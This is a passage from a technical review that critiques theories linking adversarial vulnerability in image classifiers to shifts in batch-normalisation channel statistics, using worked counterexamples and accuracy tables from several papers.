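If every column sum $c_j$ is 1, the right-hand side is the sum of the original squares. The average of the means then stays the same, so their variance cannot rise. In matrix terms, $I - W^\top W$ is positive semidefinite, so $\mu^\top(I - W^\top W)\mu$ is never negative for any means $\mu$. If any column sum differs from 1, at least one eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ exceeds 1 and this guarantee no longer holds.

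The same argument applies to the average variance within images. An attacked image's deviations from its own mean are the same blend of the clean images' deviations from theirs, so the inequality applies at every position, and averaging over positions gives the result.

The variance of the variances can still rise. For example, P, its opposite (3, 1, 1, 3), the image (1, 1, 3, 3) and its opposite (3, 3, 1, 1) all have mean 2 and variance 1. Suppose the attack blends P and its opposite 90 to 10, and the other pair 99 to 1, with each image keeping the larger share of itself. All rows and columns of $W$ sum to one, but the variances fall to 0.64 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second.

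The column condition is hard for an attack to meet. The column sum $c_j$ is the total weight that clean image $j$ has in the attacked batch, and it must equal exactly 1. In the example with four images, it is 1.19 for each outer image and 0.81 for each inner one. Suppose instead that ten images each move a tenth of the way towards the same picture of a cat in the batch. Their weights on the cat already add up to 1, so to meet the condition, the attacked cat image would have to be the average of the other ten images, with no weight on the original cat. No attack with a limit of 8/255 could produce that from an ordinary photograph. Standard attacks also compute each image's perturbation separately, so nothing coordinates the weights across the batch.

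The condition also leaves the batch average of every feature unchanged, so it cannot hold for the final channel means in Bai and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks, where attacks generally raised those means.

The intuition behind the propositions is still sensible. If each image moved a tenth of the way towards a different, randomly assigned image, all the column sums would be one, and the variance of the means would fall by about 18% in a large batch. An attack whose directions are spread this evenly over the images would make their statistics more alike. Whether real attacks behave this way has to be measured.

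### Many attack steps

Wang and colleagues try to get past the problem of eigenvalues above 1 by treating an attack as a series of steps, each with its own weight matrix. They argue that after enough steps all the images shrink to a single point, where the variances are zero. They concede that this never happens in practice, because the perturbation and the number of steps are both limited. But they reason that the product of the matrices gains more and more zero eigenvalues as the steps accumulate, so the variance becomes likely to fall.

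Repeating the step from the first counterexample never brings the four images to a single point, because the left-hand pair and the right-hand pair never blend with each other. The variance is 0.510 after one step and 0.546 after two. In the long run the images settle at two points, −0.952 and 0.952, with a variance of 0.907. The convergence proof does not cover this case because it divides by a factor that is zero here.

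Adding a tiny weight between the two pairs would make all four images converge eventually, but only after the variance had risen almost to 0.907. So even where the limit is right, it doesn't determine whether the variance will be higher or lower after the 100 steps of a typical PGD test. The claim about the variance of the variances has no other support, since its proof consists of the limit and an appeal to the trend.

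Splitting the attack into steps also makes the hull assumption stronger. Each step has to keep every image inside the hull of the images produced by the previous step, and that hull can only shrink.

### The "high probability"

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the images, the attack or the network is random, but they offer a geometric argument that could supply a probability. The argument treats the list of $N$ means as one point in $N$-dimensional space. If the average of the means doesn't change, their variance falls exactly when this point moves inside the sphere that is centered on the origin and passes through the point's old position. The hull assumption confines the new point to a cube, in which every coordinate lies between the smallest and the largest clean mean. Wang and colleagues state that at least half of the cube's volume always lies inside the sphere, and often much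 more. If all positions in the cube were equally likely, that share would be the probability they need.

They illustrate this with drawings for two images, where it is correct, but it fails for larger numbers of images. For ten images, one with mean −1, one with mean 1 and eight with mean 0, the cube has sides of length 2 and a volume of 1,024. The sphere has radius $\sqrt2$ and encloses a volume of about 82, so less than 8% of the cube can lie inside it. For 128 images whose means follow a Gaussian distribution, practically none of the cube lies inside the sphere. By this reasoning, an attack on a batch of ordinary size would almost certainly make the means more different.

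That conclusion would also be wrong, because a limited attack moves the point only a short way and cannot reach most of the cube. The hull assumption still favours narrowing slightly, because the image with the highest mean can only move down and the one with the lowest can only move up. But in a large batch, changes in the many images in between can easily outweigh this effect.

### Pixels and features

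The propositions concern features, but Wang and colleagues justify the hull assumption by how an attack moves an image. An attack can barely change an image's mean pixel value, so it can barely narrow the spread of those means across images. The justification also doesn't automatically carry over to features, because a blend of images does not generally produce the same blend of their features.

Unlike a convolution, a ReLU doesn't preserve blends. With 2 subtracted, image P has a mean of 0.5 after the ReLU, and so does the same image with its signs flipped. The blend halfway between them is zero everywhere, so its mean after the ReLU is 0, outside the range of the two originals. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, followed a straight line between two CIFAR-10 images through a 20-layer ResNet and found that the path through its 64 final features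 was strongly curved. The hull assumption therefore needs to be justified separately for each layer where the statistics are measured.

### The hull in high dimensions

Wang and colleagues support the hull assumption with a two-dimensional picture. Most points in a large two-dimensional cloud have neighbours on all sides, but hardly any do in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball. For large $d$, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the existing ones only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. At $d = 100$ that is roughly $10^{13}$ points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

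Real images follow a similar pattern. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from the 512 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 features and to zero with 30. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the training hull, both in pixels and in a ResNet's 64 final features.

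These results are about new images, whereas an attacked image starts from a clean image in the set. They still matter because an image outside the hull of all the others is a corner of the full hull, and most directions from a corner lead out of the hull. From a corner of a 64-dimensional cube, only about one random direction in $10^{19}$ leads inside. An attack's direction isn't random, but the attacked image stays in the hull only if that direction is a sum of steps towards other clean images. FGSM changes every colour value by the same amount up or down, and nothing in that procedure makes the resulting direction such a sum.

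This is even harder with a single batch, because the convex hull of 128 images has at most 127 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never lies in the hull when the space has more dimensions than there are points.

Yousefzadeh's 2022 paper provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that PGD and DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small perturbation reaching the decision boundary, move test images towards the hull of the training images in feature space. In its worked example, the distance to the hull fell from 0.845 to 0.640, so the attacked image was still outside it. The paper's hull was also not built from the clean versions of the attacked images.

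Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the broader conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues. He compressed the 128 activations of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images did lie inside the training hull. This doesn't fix the proof, because the compression is nonlinear, so a blend of the compressed numbers is not a blend of the channel means. The test images were also clean, not adversarial.

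The assumption is easier to defend for one channel at a time. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a feature map usually has only 4 by 4 positions, so the hull has at most 16 dimensions. The claim about means only requires each attacked image's channel mean to stay between the smallest and largest clean ones, which is quite likely with thousands of images. But the example with four images also meets this weaker requirement and its variance still rises, so the condition on the columns is the more serious gap.

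### Proof and observation

With that condition added, blends provably have a lower variance of the means and a lower average variance within images. Nobody has shown that PGD or CW perturbations satisfy the condition, and the variance of the variances can rise even when they do. The narrowing is still only an observation from one network, where Wang and colleagues found that it grew as PGD took more steps, while the average of the means hardly changed. An attacker could look for perturbations that change the prediction but keep the images' statistics as far apart as before.

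## What the clean statistics say about the class

Restoring an image's channel statistics can restore its prediction only if those statistics help determine the class. In the last layer of a ResNet, they determine it completely. In earlier layers, they carry a lot of information about an image's style, but there is less evidence that they carry much about its class.

### The last layer

A ResNet's class scores are weighted sums of its final channel means. So if the network classifies 95% of clean images correctly, its last layer is a linear classifier that identifies the class of those images from the means alone with 95% accuracy.

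Suppose a network has three final channels and two classes. The cat score weights the channel means by 1, −0.5 and 0.2, and the dog score weights them by −0.5, 1 and 0.2. The first two rows show a photograph of a cat before and after an attack. The third row shows the clean photograph with a much larger change in the third channel.

| | Channel means | Cat score | Dog score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
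| Clean | 1.20, 1.00, 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 | Cat |
| Attacked | 1.08, 1.12, 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | Dog |
| Third mean halved | 1.20, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Cat |

The attack moves two of the means by 0.12 in opposite directions, which flips the prediction but leaves the average of the three means at 1.4. Halving the third mean is a change more than eight times as large, but it doesn't change the cat class's lead because that channel has the same weight for both classes.

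At this layer, "the prediction changed" and "the means crossed the decision boundary" describe the same event, so the shift doesn't explain the error. An explanation has to show how earlier layers turn a small change in the pixels into such a large shift in the final means.

Returning the final means to their original values would restore the prediction. But to do this for a single image, a defence would need to identify which side of the boundary the means started on, which amounts to identifying the class.

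### Style in the earlier layers

Earlier in the network, the next convolution also uses the arrangement of values within each feature map, so the means and spreads are only part of what it receives. Research on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, gives an idea of what this part contains. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replace each channel mean and spread of a photograph $x$ with those of a painting $y$:

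$$\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

Applying this to image P from the first example, with image Q's statistics, turns P's 1s into 7s and its 3s into 13s. The result has Q's mean of 10 and spread of 3, but the large values still lie on the same diagonal as in P.

Huang and Belongie compute the features with the first nine of the 16 convolutional layers in VGG-19, an image classifier, and train a second network to turn the altered features back into a picture. The output keeps the layout of the photograph and takes on the look of the painting. In their example, a channel detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting with many such strokes has a high mean in that channel, and the output gets the same mean.

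Huang and Belongie tested whether the statistics reflect anything beyond contrast. Instance normalisation gives all images the same mean and standard deviation in each channel, and style transfer networks were known to learn faster with it than with batch normalisation. This advantage persisted when all the training images had the same contrast, but became much smaller when another network had already given them all the same style. Instance normalisation therefore removes mostly style, of which contrast is only a part.

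### Domains and depth

A domain is a kind of image, such as photographs or sketches, and different domains can show the same classes. A statistic carries domain information if it helps identify an image's domain, and class information if it helps identify what the image shows. The same statistic can carry both. For example, a channel that responds to stripes may have a high mean for zebras and also for engravings.

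In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) used PACS, a set of 9,991 images that show seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They plotted the channel means and standard deviations from the first block of a ResNet-18, and the four domains formed clearly separate clusters. Their method, MixStyle, blends each training image's channel statistics with those of another image but keeps the original label. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, placing MixStyle after different blocks of the network.

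| Blocks followed by MixStyle | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| 1 | 80.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6% |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3% |

In the first three blocks, a network can often lose an image's own statistics during training and still end up more accurate on a new domain, which suggests that those statistics are not an important source of class information. *Two at Once* (2018) reports a less sharp change between shallow and deep layers. Differences in appearance lie mainly in the shallow half of the network, while content information is strongest in deep layers but also exists in shallow ones.

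The drop after the fourth block follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of the last layer, so it is weak evidence that class information appears there. MixStyle normalises each map and then adds the blended mean. The normalised part averages to zero, so the classifier receives only the blended means. MixStyle is active half the time, and in half of those cases the other image supplies the larger share of the blend. With seven classes, this means roughly a fifth of the classifier's training inputs are mostly another class's means under the wrong label.

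### Random shifts in training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use random noise instead of a second image. Their method, Domain Shifts with Uncertainty (DSU), replaces the channel mean and spread of each training image with

$$\hat\mu_{b,c} = \mu_{b,c} + g\,s_{\mu,c}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{b,c} = \sigma_{b,c} + g'\,s_{\sigma,c},$$

where $s_{\mu,c}$ and $s_{\sigma,c}$ are the spreads across images defined earlier, and $g$ and $g'$ are fresh draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. By default the module acts half the time during training, and it is absent at test time. Its purpose is to get the network used to many possible shifts in style.

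On PACS, average accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 79.0% to 84.1%. The gains were largest for art paintings (74.3% to 83.6%) and sketches (68.7% to 77.6%), while accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%. DSU also helped a network trained on video-game scenes label the parts of real street scenes, raising its score for the overlap between predicted and true regions from 37.0% to 43.1%. *PatchDSU* (2025) extends the method to recognising spoken keywords.

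The scale of the noise mattered. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1 lowered the PACS average to 76.9%, and using the same average scale for every channel gave only 80.2%. How much a channel's statistics vary between images is evidently a useful guide to how far they can shift without harm.

Unlike MixStyle, DSU did no harm after the fourth block. Accuracy was highest when DSU acted at all six positions tested, the last of which is directly before the final averaging. This is probably because DSU draws its noise separately for each channel, so the noise partly cancels when the channels are summed. If 512 channels each contribute one unit to a class's lead, and the noise in each is also one unit, the lead is 512 units and the noise in the sum is about 23. MixStyle mixes in the means of a second image. These differ from the first image's means in a coordinated way, as an attacker's changes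 do, so their effects add up.

Li, Dai and colleagues compared channel statistics for images of a single category across domains. After the second block of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the average statistics for art paintings differed clearly from those for the training domains. Since the category was the same, this difference was due to domain. Training with DSU made it smaller.

The term "domain characteristics" changed meaning when Wang and colleagues adapted DSU for FSU, their defence against attacks. Li, Dai and colleagues, who introduced DSU, define domain characteristics as information specific to a domain but "less relevant to the task objectives". Wang and colleagues write of recovering "domain characteristics for classification", which they equate with the distinctions between examples. Evidence that early-layer statistics carry domain information in the first sense doesn't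 show that they carry it in the second. Li, Dai and colleagues also didn't test DSU against adversarial attacks. Their closest test used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, on which DSU lowered the usual error score from 76.2 to 73.4.

### Direct evidence of class information

Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* that the mean and standard deviation of a single image's features should be kept because they help identify its class. In their most direct test, they gave a ResNet-110 only these statistics from the first layer, and it sorted the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100 into their 100 classes much better than random guessing.

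In that test, however, Li, Wu and colleagues averaged across channels at each position rather than computing each channel's mean and spread. This produces one value per position, which preserves the layout of the image. The outline of a cat, for example, is still visible in the result. A channel mean discards this layout, so the test provides little evidence about channel means.

Their training method, Moment Exchange, does have a version that uses channel means and spreads. It gives one image the statistics of another and trains the network to predict both labels, with 90% of the weight on the first image's label in the usual setting. If the borrowed statistics carry information about the second image's class, the network can learn to use it. These are the error rates for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs:

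| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.3% |
| Mixed labels, with no exchange of statistics | 26.0% |
| Exchange of channel means and spreads | 25.7% |
| Exchange of means and spreads at each position | 25.5% |

Half the improvement from exchanging channel statistics also appears when only the labels change. The remaining 0.3 points are less than twice the standard error of the difference, and 25.7% was the best result from three places in the network. The other two gave 26.0% and 26.2%. So the experiment is only weak evidence that the channel statistics of early and middle layers contain some class information.

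The best label weights support the same conclusion. On ImageNet, giving the second image's label 10% or 30% of the weight worked better than giving it 50% or 70%. Li, Wu and colleagues infer that the statistics hold less information than the normalised features. That experiment again used statistics computed at each position, which should be the more informative kind.

### Attacking the statistics directly

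The studies so far train networks to tolerate altered statistics. Shu, Wu and colleagues, in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, look for the most damaging alteration. Their module, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), changes each value $z$ in channel $c$ to

$$\delta_{\sigma,c}\,(z - m_c) + \delta_{\mu,c}\,m_c,$$

where $m_c$ is the batch mean. PGD chooses the two multipliers for each channel to increase the loss, and all images in the batch share them. In the main setting the multipliers start at 1 and can go as low as −0.1 or as high as 2.1, so an attack can wipe out a channel's batch mean or double it.

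To measure the damage, Shu and colleagues converted the altered features back into pictures and classified them with a standard ResNet-50, which gets 76.1% of the original ImageNet photographs right. With features from VGG-19, accuracy was 45.8% on pictures converted without any attack and 1.6% on attacked ones. With features from the early layers of a ResNet-50, it was 65.7% and 0.4%. Changing the channel statistics in a fairly early layer is therefore enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even when every image in the batch gets the same change.

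Some of the pictures suggest why. A zebra loses its stripes and a dog's fur becomes smooth, so the attack removes textures that help to identify the animal as well as changing the style. Here class and domain information overlap. These changes are also very large and easily visible, so they don't show that the shifts caused by an 8/255 pixel perturbation are large enough to matter in the same layers.

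Shu and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on clean and altered features together, placing AdvBN after the first of its four stages. They compared it with a network fine-tuned on images with PGD perturbations. The first row below is an error score, so lower is better, and the other rows are accuracies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on attacked pixels | Training with AdvBN |
|---|---|---|---|
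| Corrupted photographs | 76.7 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Photographs with Instagram filters | 67.2% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Photographs in the style of paintings | 7.4% | 9.1% | 11.9% |

All four tests involve changes in appearance across a whole set of images, and AdvBN did best on each. But it protected only slightly against its own attack. Accuracy on the converted pictures rose from 1.6% to 4.7% with VGG-19 features and from 0.4% to 1.7% with ResNet-50 features. Shu and colleagues did not test the network against pixel attacks.

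Part of the gain came from switching the stored batch normalisation statistics. The fine-tuned network has two sets, one from clean features and one from altered features, and Shu and colleagues used the second set for the last two tests. With the first set, accuracy was 26.4% on sketches and 9.0% on the painted styles, so the switch accounts for 2.9 of the 4.5 points gained on the painted styles. This is a simple form of recalibration, and it works here because the whole test set differs from ordinary photographs in a similar way.

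The effect of AdvBN again depended on its depth in the network. Among networks that also trained with AutoAugment, a set of automatic image transformations, placing AdvBN after the first stage gave an error score of 68.6 on corrupted photographs. Placing it after the third stage gave 75.0, worse than the 72.1 of AutoAugment alone. Shu and colleagues suggest that altering more abstract features may make them too chaotic to classify. They also point out that the later placement left fewer layers to adapt, because fine-tuning changes only the layers after the module.

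### Shared and individual shifts

An attack's effect on the channel mean of image $b$ splits into two parts:

$$\mu'_{b,c} - \mu_{b,c} = \bar d_c + r_{b,c}.$$

Here $\bar d_c$ is the average shift over the batch, and $r_{b,c}$ is the rest of the shift for image $b$. Normalising a batch by its own mean removes $\bar d_c$ but leaves $r_{b,c}$, up to a common scale.

A change of domain mostly affects the shared part. If every image in the batch is a sketch, they all lack colour and shading, and the statistics of many channels move together. Huang and Belongie describe batch normalisation as centring a batch on one style while the individual images still differ from one another.

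In a batch with a normal mix of classes, the pooled statistics can't be used to tell which image belongs to which class, so Li, Wu and colleagues regard statistics pooled across images as biases with "no predictive information". An attack meant only to cause errors also pushes each image away from its own class, so the shifts of different images can cancel in the batch average.

Suppose the cat photograph from the earlier example is in a batch with a dog photograph whose first two channel means are 1.00 and 1.20. The attack moves both images across the boundary.

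| | Cat image, channels 1 and 2 | Dog image, channels 1 and 2 | Batch average, each channel | Spread across images, each channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.20, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Attacked | 1.08, 1.12 | 1.12, 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Attacked, with spread restored | 1.00, 1.20 | 1.20, 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The batch average doesn't change, so normalising by it can't undo the attack. The two images' means move closer together, as in the curves from Wang and colleagues. The last row shows the result of moving them apart again until the batch average and the spread across images both match their clean values exactly. The cat image now has the dog image's clean means, and vice versa. Both predictions are still wrong, and the wrong class's lead has grown from 0.06 to 0.30.

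A batch correction works much better when the attack pushes every image towards the same class. If both images had moved towards "cat" by 0.12 in each channel, only the dog would be misclassified, and subtracting the shared shift would correct the error.

Real attacks on whole test sets seem to produce some shared shift. Awais and colleagues measured similar offsets from batch to batch, and Bai and colleagues found a general rise in channel means. Removing the shared part could bring the later layers' inputs back towards the range those layers learned from, which might correct some predictions even though the batch statistics don't identify any image's class. Neither group measured how much of an individual image's shift is shared with the rest of its batch.

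## Normalising an attacked batch by its own statistics

Batch normalisation can remove any shift that the images in a batch share. During training it normalises each batch by that batch's own mean and variance, and a defender can make it do the same at test time instead of using the stored statistics. This requires no retraining or knowledge of the attack. When Awais and colleagues made this change, the accuracy of a ResNet-20 under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. Other experiments cast doubt on whether correcting the shift explains much of that gain.

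### Shared and individual shifts after normalisation

As before, let the attack move the channel mean of image $b$ by $\bar d_c + r_{b,c}$, where $\bar d_c$ is the average shift over the batch. With the stored statistics, and again leaving out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\eta$, the image's mean after normalisation is

$$\frac{\mu_{b,c} + \bar d_c + r_{b,c} - \hat m_c}{\sqrt{\hat v_c}}.$$

The attacked batch has mean $m_c + \bar d_c$, where $m_c$ is the mean of the same batch before the attack. Subtracting that instead gives

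$$\frac{\mu_{b,c} + r_{b,c} - m_c}{\sqrt{v'_c}},$$

where $v'_c$ is the variance of the attacked batch. The shared shift has gone, but the individual shift $r_{b,c}$ is still there. A shared change of scale also disappears, because multiplying every value in the channel by the same positive number multiplies the batch's standard deviation by that number too. The replacement therefore exactly reverses any change from $z$ to $a_c z + d_c$, as long as $a_c$ and $d_c$ are the same for every image.

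Images P and Q from the first example have channel means of 2 and 10, a pooled mean of 6 and a pooled standard deviation of 4.58. Suppose the stored statistics match these clean values. One attack adds 3 to every value in both images. Another adds 9 to P and subtracts 3 from Q, which is the same average shift of 3 plus individual shifts of 6 for P and −6 for Q.

| | Channel means of P and Q | Normalised by stored statistics | Normalised by the batch's own statistics |
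|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 10 | −0.87, 0.87 | −0.87, 0.87 |
| Both raised by 3 | 5, 13 | −0.22, 1.53 | −0.87, 0.87 |
| P raised by 9, Q lowered by 3 | 11, 7 | 1.09, 0.22 | 0.67, −0.67 |

Normalising the batch by its own statistics undoes the first attack completely. After the second attack, it centres the batch again, but P still has a higher mean than Q, while in the clean batch Q's mean is higher.

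In a real network, the replacement acts at every batch normalisation layer, so correcting an early layer also changes the shift that reaches later layers. This might reduce some individual shifts as well, but the formula does not guarantee it.

### Accuracy with stored and batch statistics

Awais and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks on batches of 128 attacked images. Each cell below gives the accuracy with stored statistics, then with batch statistics. The limits apply to FGSM and PGD.

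| Network and dataset | Limit | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.2 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 59.6 → 91.7 | 7.7 → 69.3 | 6.9 → 46.2 |
| ResNet-20, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.06 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 41.7 → 73.8 | 1.5 → 32.3 | 2.2 → 25.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 48.3 → 67.3 | 23.1 → 46.6 | 23.7 → 40.7 |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 93.1 → 89.8 | 53.6 → 74.3 | 25.5 → 52.5 | 27.5 → 43.7 |
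| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 93.6 → 89.1 | 56.0 → 72.3 | 29.1 → 55.1 | 29.5 → 44.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 91.7 → 89.3 | 70.2 → 81.3 | 63.6 → 73.4 | 57.9 → 67.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 65.6 → 81.1 | 53.7 → 57.6 | 48.7 → 63.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 → 58.7 | 20.2 → 31.3 | 7.3 → 18.5 | 8.8 → 29.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 12.5 → 29.2 | 4.4 → 19.0 | 3.4 → 21.0 |

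Accuracy under attack rises in every row, although clean accuracy usually falls. The networks remain vulnerable, however. PGD still lowers the corrected ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 41 points, compared with 69 before the correction. Awais and colleagues nevertheless take the improvement as proof that inaccurate stored statistics cause the vulnerability, and they claim in their abstract that the vulnerability due to batch normalisation "disappears".

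VGG-16 gains only 3.9 points under PGD, while the three ResNets gain between 23 and 27. Awais and colleagues suggest that VGG depends less on batch normalisation because its design is older, or that its larger number of parameters already makes it more robust. Neither suggestion explains why VGG-16 gains about as much as the ResNets under FGSM and CW.

They also report that the replacement helps less after adversarial training, with a gain of 30.5% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 101.7% after ordinary training. They expected this because the stored statistics then come partly from attacked images. But these are relative gains, and adversarial training raises the starting accuracy. The ResNet-20's 23.5-point gain after ordinary training would be a relative gain of only 39% for a network that started at 60%.

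### Which network the attack targeted

The meaning of these figures depends on how Awais and colleagues computed the perturbations, which they don't state. If they used the network with stored statistics, the second figure in each cell only measures how well the perturbations transfer to a slightly different network. Poor transfer can make a network look robust, as it did when Mądry and colleagues used an independently trained copy of their network. If Awais and colleagues recomputed the perturbations with batch statistics, the second figures describe a white-box attack on the corrected network.

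Implementations differ in which statistics they use when generating attacks during training. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the code for TRADES uses stored statistics, while the code of Rice and colleagues (2020) uses batch statistics. Together with other small differences in settings, such choices changed robust accuracy by as much as 5 points.

The results are ambiguous. On VGG-16, the replacement recovers much more accuracy under FGSM and CW than under PGD. One would expect this from transfer, because PGD can push an input well inside the wrong class. But the ResNets on CIFAR-10 gain more accuracy under PGD than under CW.

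A ResNet-20 without normalisation scored 29.0% under PGD in the same paper, which favours the transfer explanation. If bad stored statistics were the only problem with batch normalisation, correcting them should bring the network to roughly that level, not to 46.6%. The comparison is rough because the network without normalisation also had a lower clean accuracy of 82.9%.

The attacks may also have been weak. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) reports that ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation scored 36% (ResNet-50) and 56% (VGG-16) under PGD with a limit of only 1/255. The corresponding networks in the table above scored 29% and 54% at a limit of 0.02, about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack with five times the limit should lower accuracy much further. The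 0.02 limit may have applied to standardised pixel values, which would make it a little over 1/255 on the ordinary scale. However, the paper's formulas for the 0.02 attack clip values to between 0 and 1, which suggests ordinary pixels and a weak attack.

### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are unreliable when few images arrive together, and accuracy collapses towards zero for very small batches. Awais and colleagues therefore designed a new layer, RobustNorm, which replaces batch normalisation during training as well as at test time:

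$$\frac{z - m_c}{(u_c - l_c)^p}.$$

Here $u_c$ and $l_c$ are the largest and smallest values of channel $c$ in the batch, and $p$ is a constant, usually 0.2. The range $u_c - l_c$ needs no running average, and Awais and colleagues hoped that dividing by it would suppress extreme values caused by the attack. A second version uses the stored mean in place of $m_c$, which makes it more dependable on small batches. These are the accuracies under PGD:

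| Network and dataset | Batch normalisation | RobustNorm | RobustNorm with stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 20.8% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 26.3% | 67.5% | 72.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 62.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4.4% | 20.5% | 18.7% |

On ImageNet, RobustNorm lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.6%. The last column is a problem for the explanation, though, because the version with a stored mean does about as well as the other one even though it corrects little. It leaves a shared shift in the channel mean uncorrected, and it hardly corrects changes of scale, because at $p = 0.2$ doubling the range increases the divisor by only 15%.

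Awais and colleagues chose $p = 0.2$ because training converged quickly with it, but they found that the version with the stored mean was more robust at $p = 0.05$. At that setting, doubling the range increases the divisor by less than 4%, so the layer does little more than subtract a constant, and its robust accuracy can't come from undoing the shift. Training without strong normalisation may produce a more robust network, or one whose gradients are less useful to these attacks. All five attacks in the paper use gradients, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

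In the abstract of their 2023 version, Muhammad and colleagues call RobustNorm "first steps towards a solution" but still attribute the vulnerability to inaccurate stored statistics.

### Whether batch normalisation causes vulnerability

Awais and colleagues were responding to *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019), which trained the same networks with and without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG network from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. Training for longer, with a higher learning rate for the normalised network, left a gap of 15 points. The gap was smaller in a wide ResNet, whose accuracy under attack was 20.3% without normalisation in most layers and 14.9% with it.

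Four pairs of ready-made VGG networks for ImageNet gave the same result. Under PGD, the versions with batch normalisation had top-five accuracy 8.5 to 11 percentage points lower than those without it. But a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet, both with batch normalisation, did about as well as the VGG networks without it, so the architecture matters a good deal too. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation.

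Unlike Awais and colleagues, they argue that batch normalisation discards information about means and variances that a network could use to tell clear examples from ambiguous ones. They also object that changing one image in a batch changes the representation of all the others. Using batch statistics at test time brings back this dependence, so by their account the correction should do harm.

Benz and colleagues tested the stored statistics more directly by training networks with three alternatives to batch normalisation that compute statistics from each image separately and store none. Layer normalisation pools all of an image's channels, group normalisation pools them in groups, and instance normalisation treats each channel separately. The figures are accuracies under PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 0.25.

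| Network and dataset | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 28.9% | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| VGG-11, SVHN | 63.9% | 51.2% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The alternatives to batch normalisation lose most of the robustness that batch normalisation loses. If outdated stored statistics were the main cause, the alternatives should do about as well as no normalisation. In the last two rows, layer and group normalisation do 3 to 6 points better than batch normalisation, and stored statistics could account for that difference. On CIFAR-10 they have no consistent advantage.

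Awais and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a ResNet-20. Layer normalisation gave higher accuracy than batch normalisation under PGD, at 30.1% against 23.8%. They concluded that the alternatives always beat batch normalisation under attack, but their figures include two exceptions. Under FGSM, accuracy was 43.4% without normalisation and 48.4% with batch normalisation. Under CW, it was 17.9% with Fixup, an initialisation that lets ResNets train without normalisation, and 23.7% with batch normalisation.

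Instance normalisation is the most informative case for channel statistics because it fixes every image's channel means and standard deviations, which removes any shift in them, shared or individual. Yet it gave the lowest robust accuracy in three of the four rows. Benz and colleagues suspect that the style information it removes is fairly robust, since changing an image's style usually requires large pixel changes. A network that can't use this information has to rely on patterns that are easier to attack.

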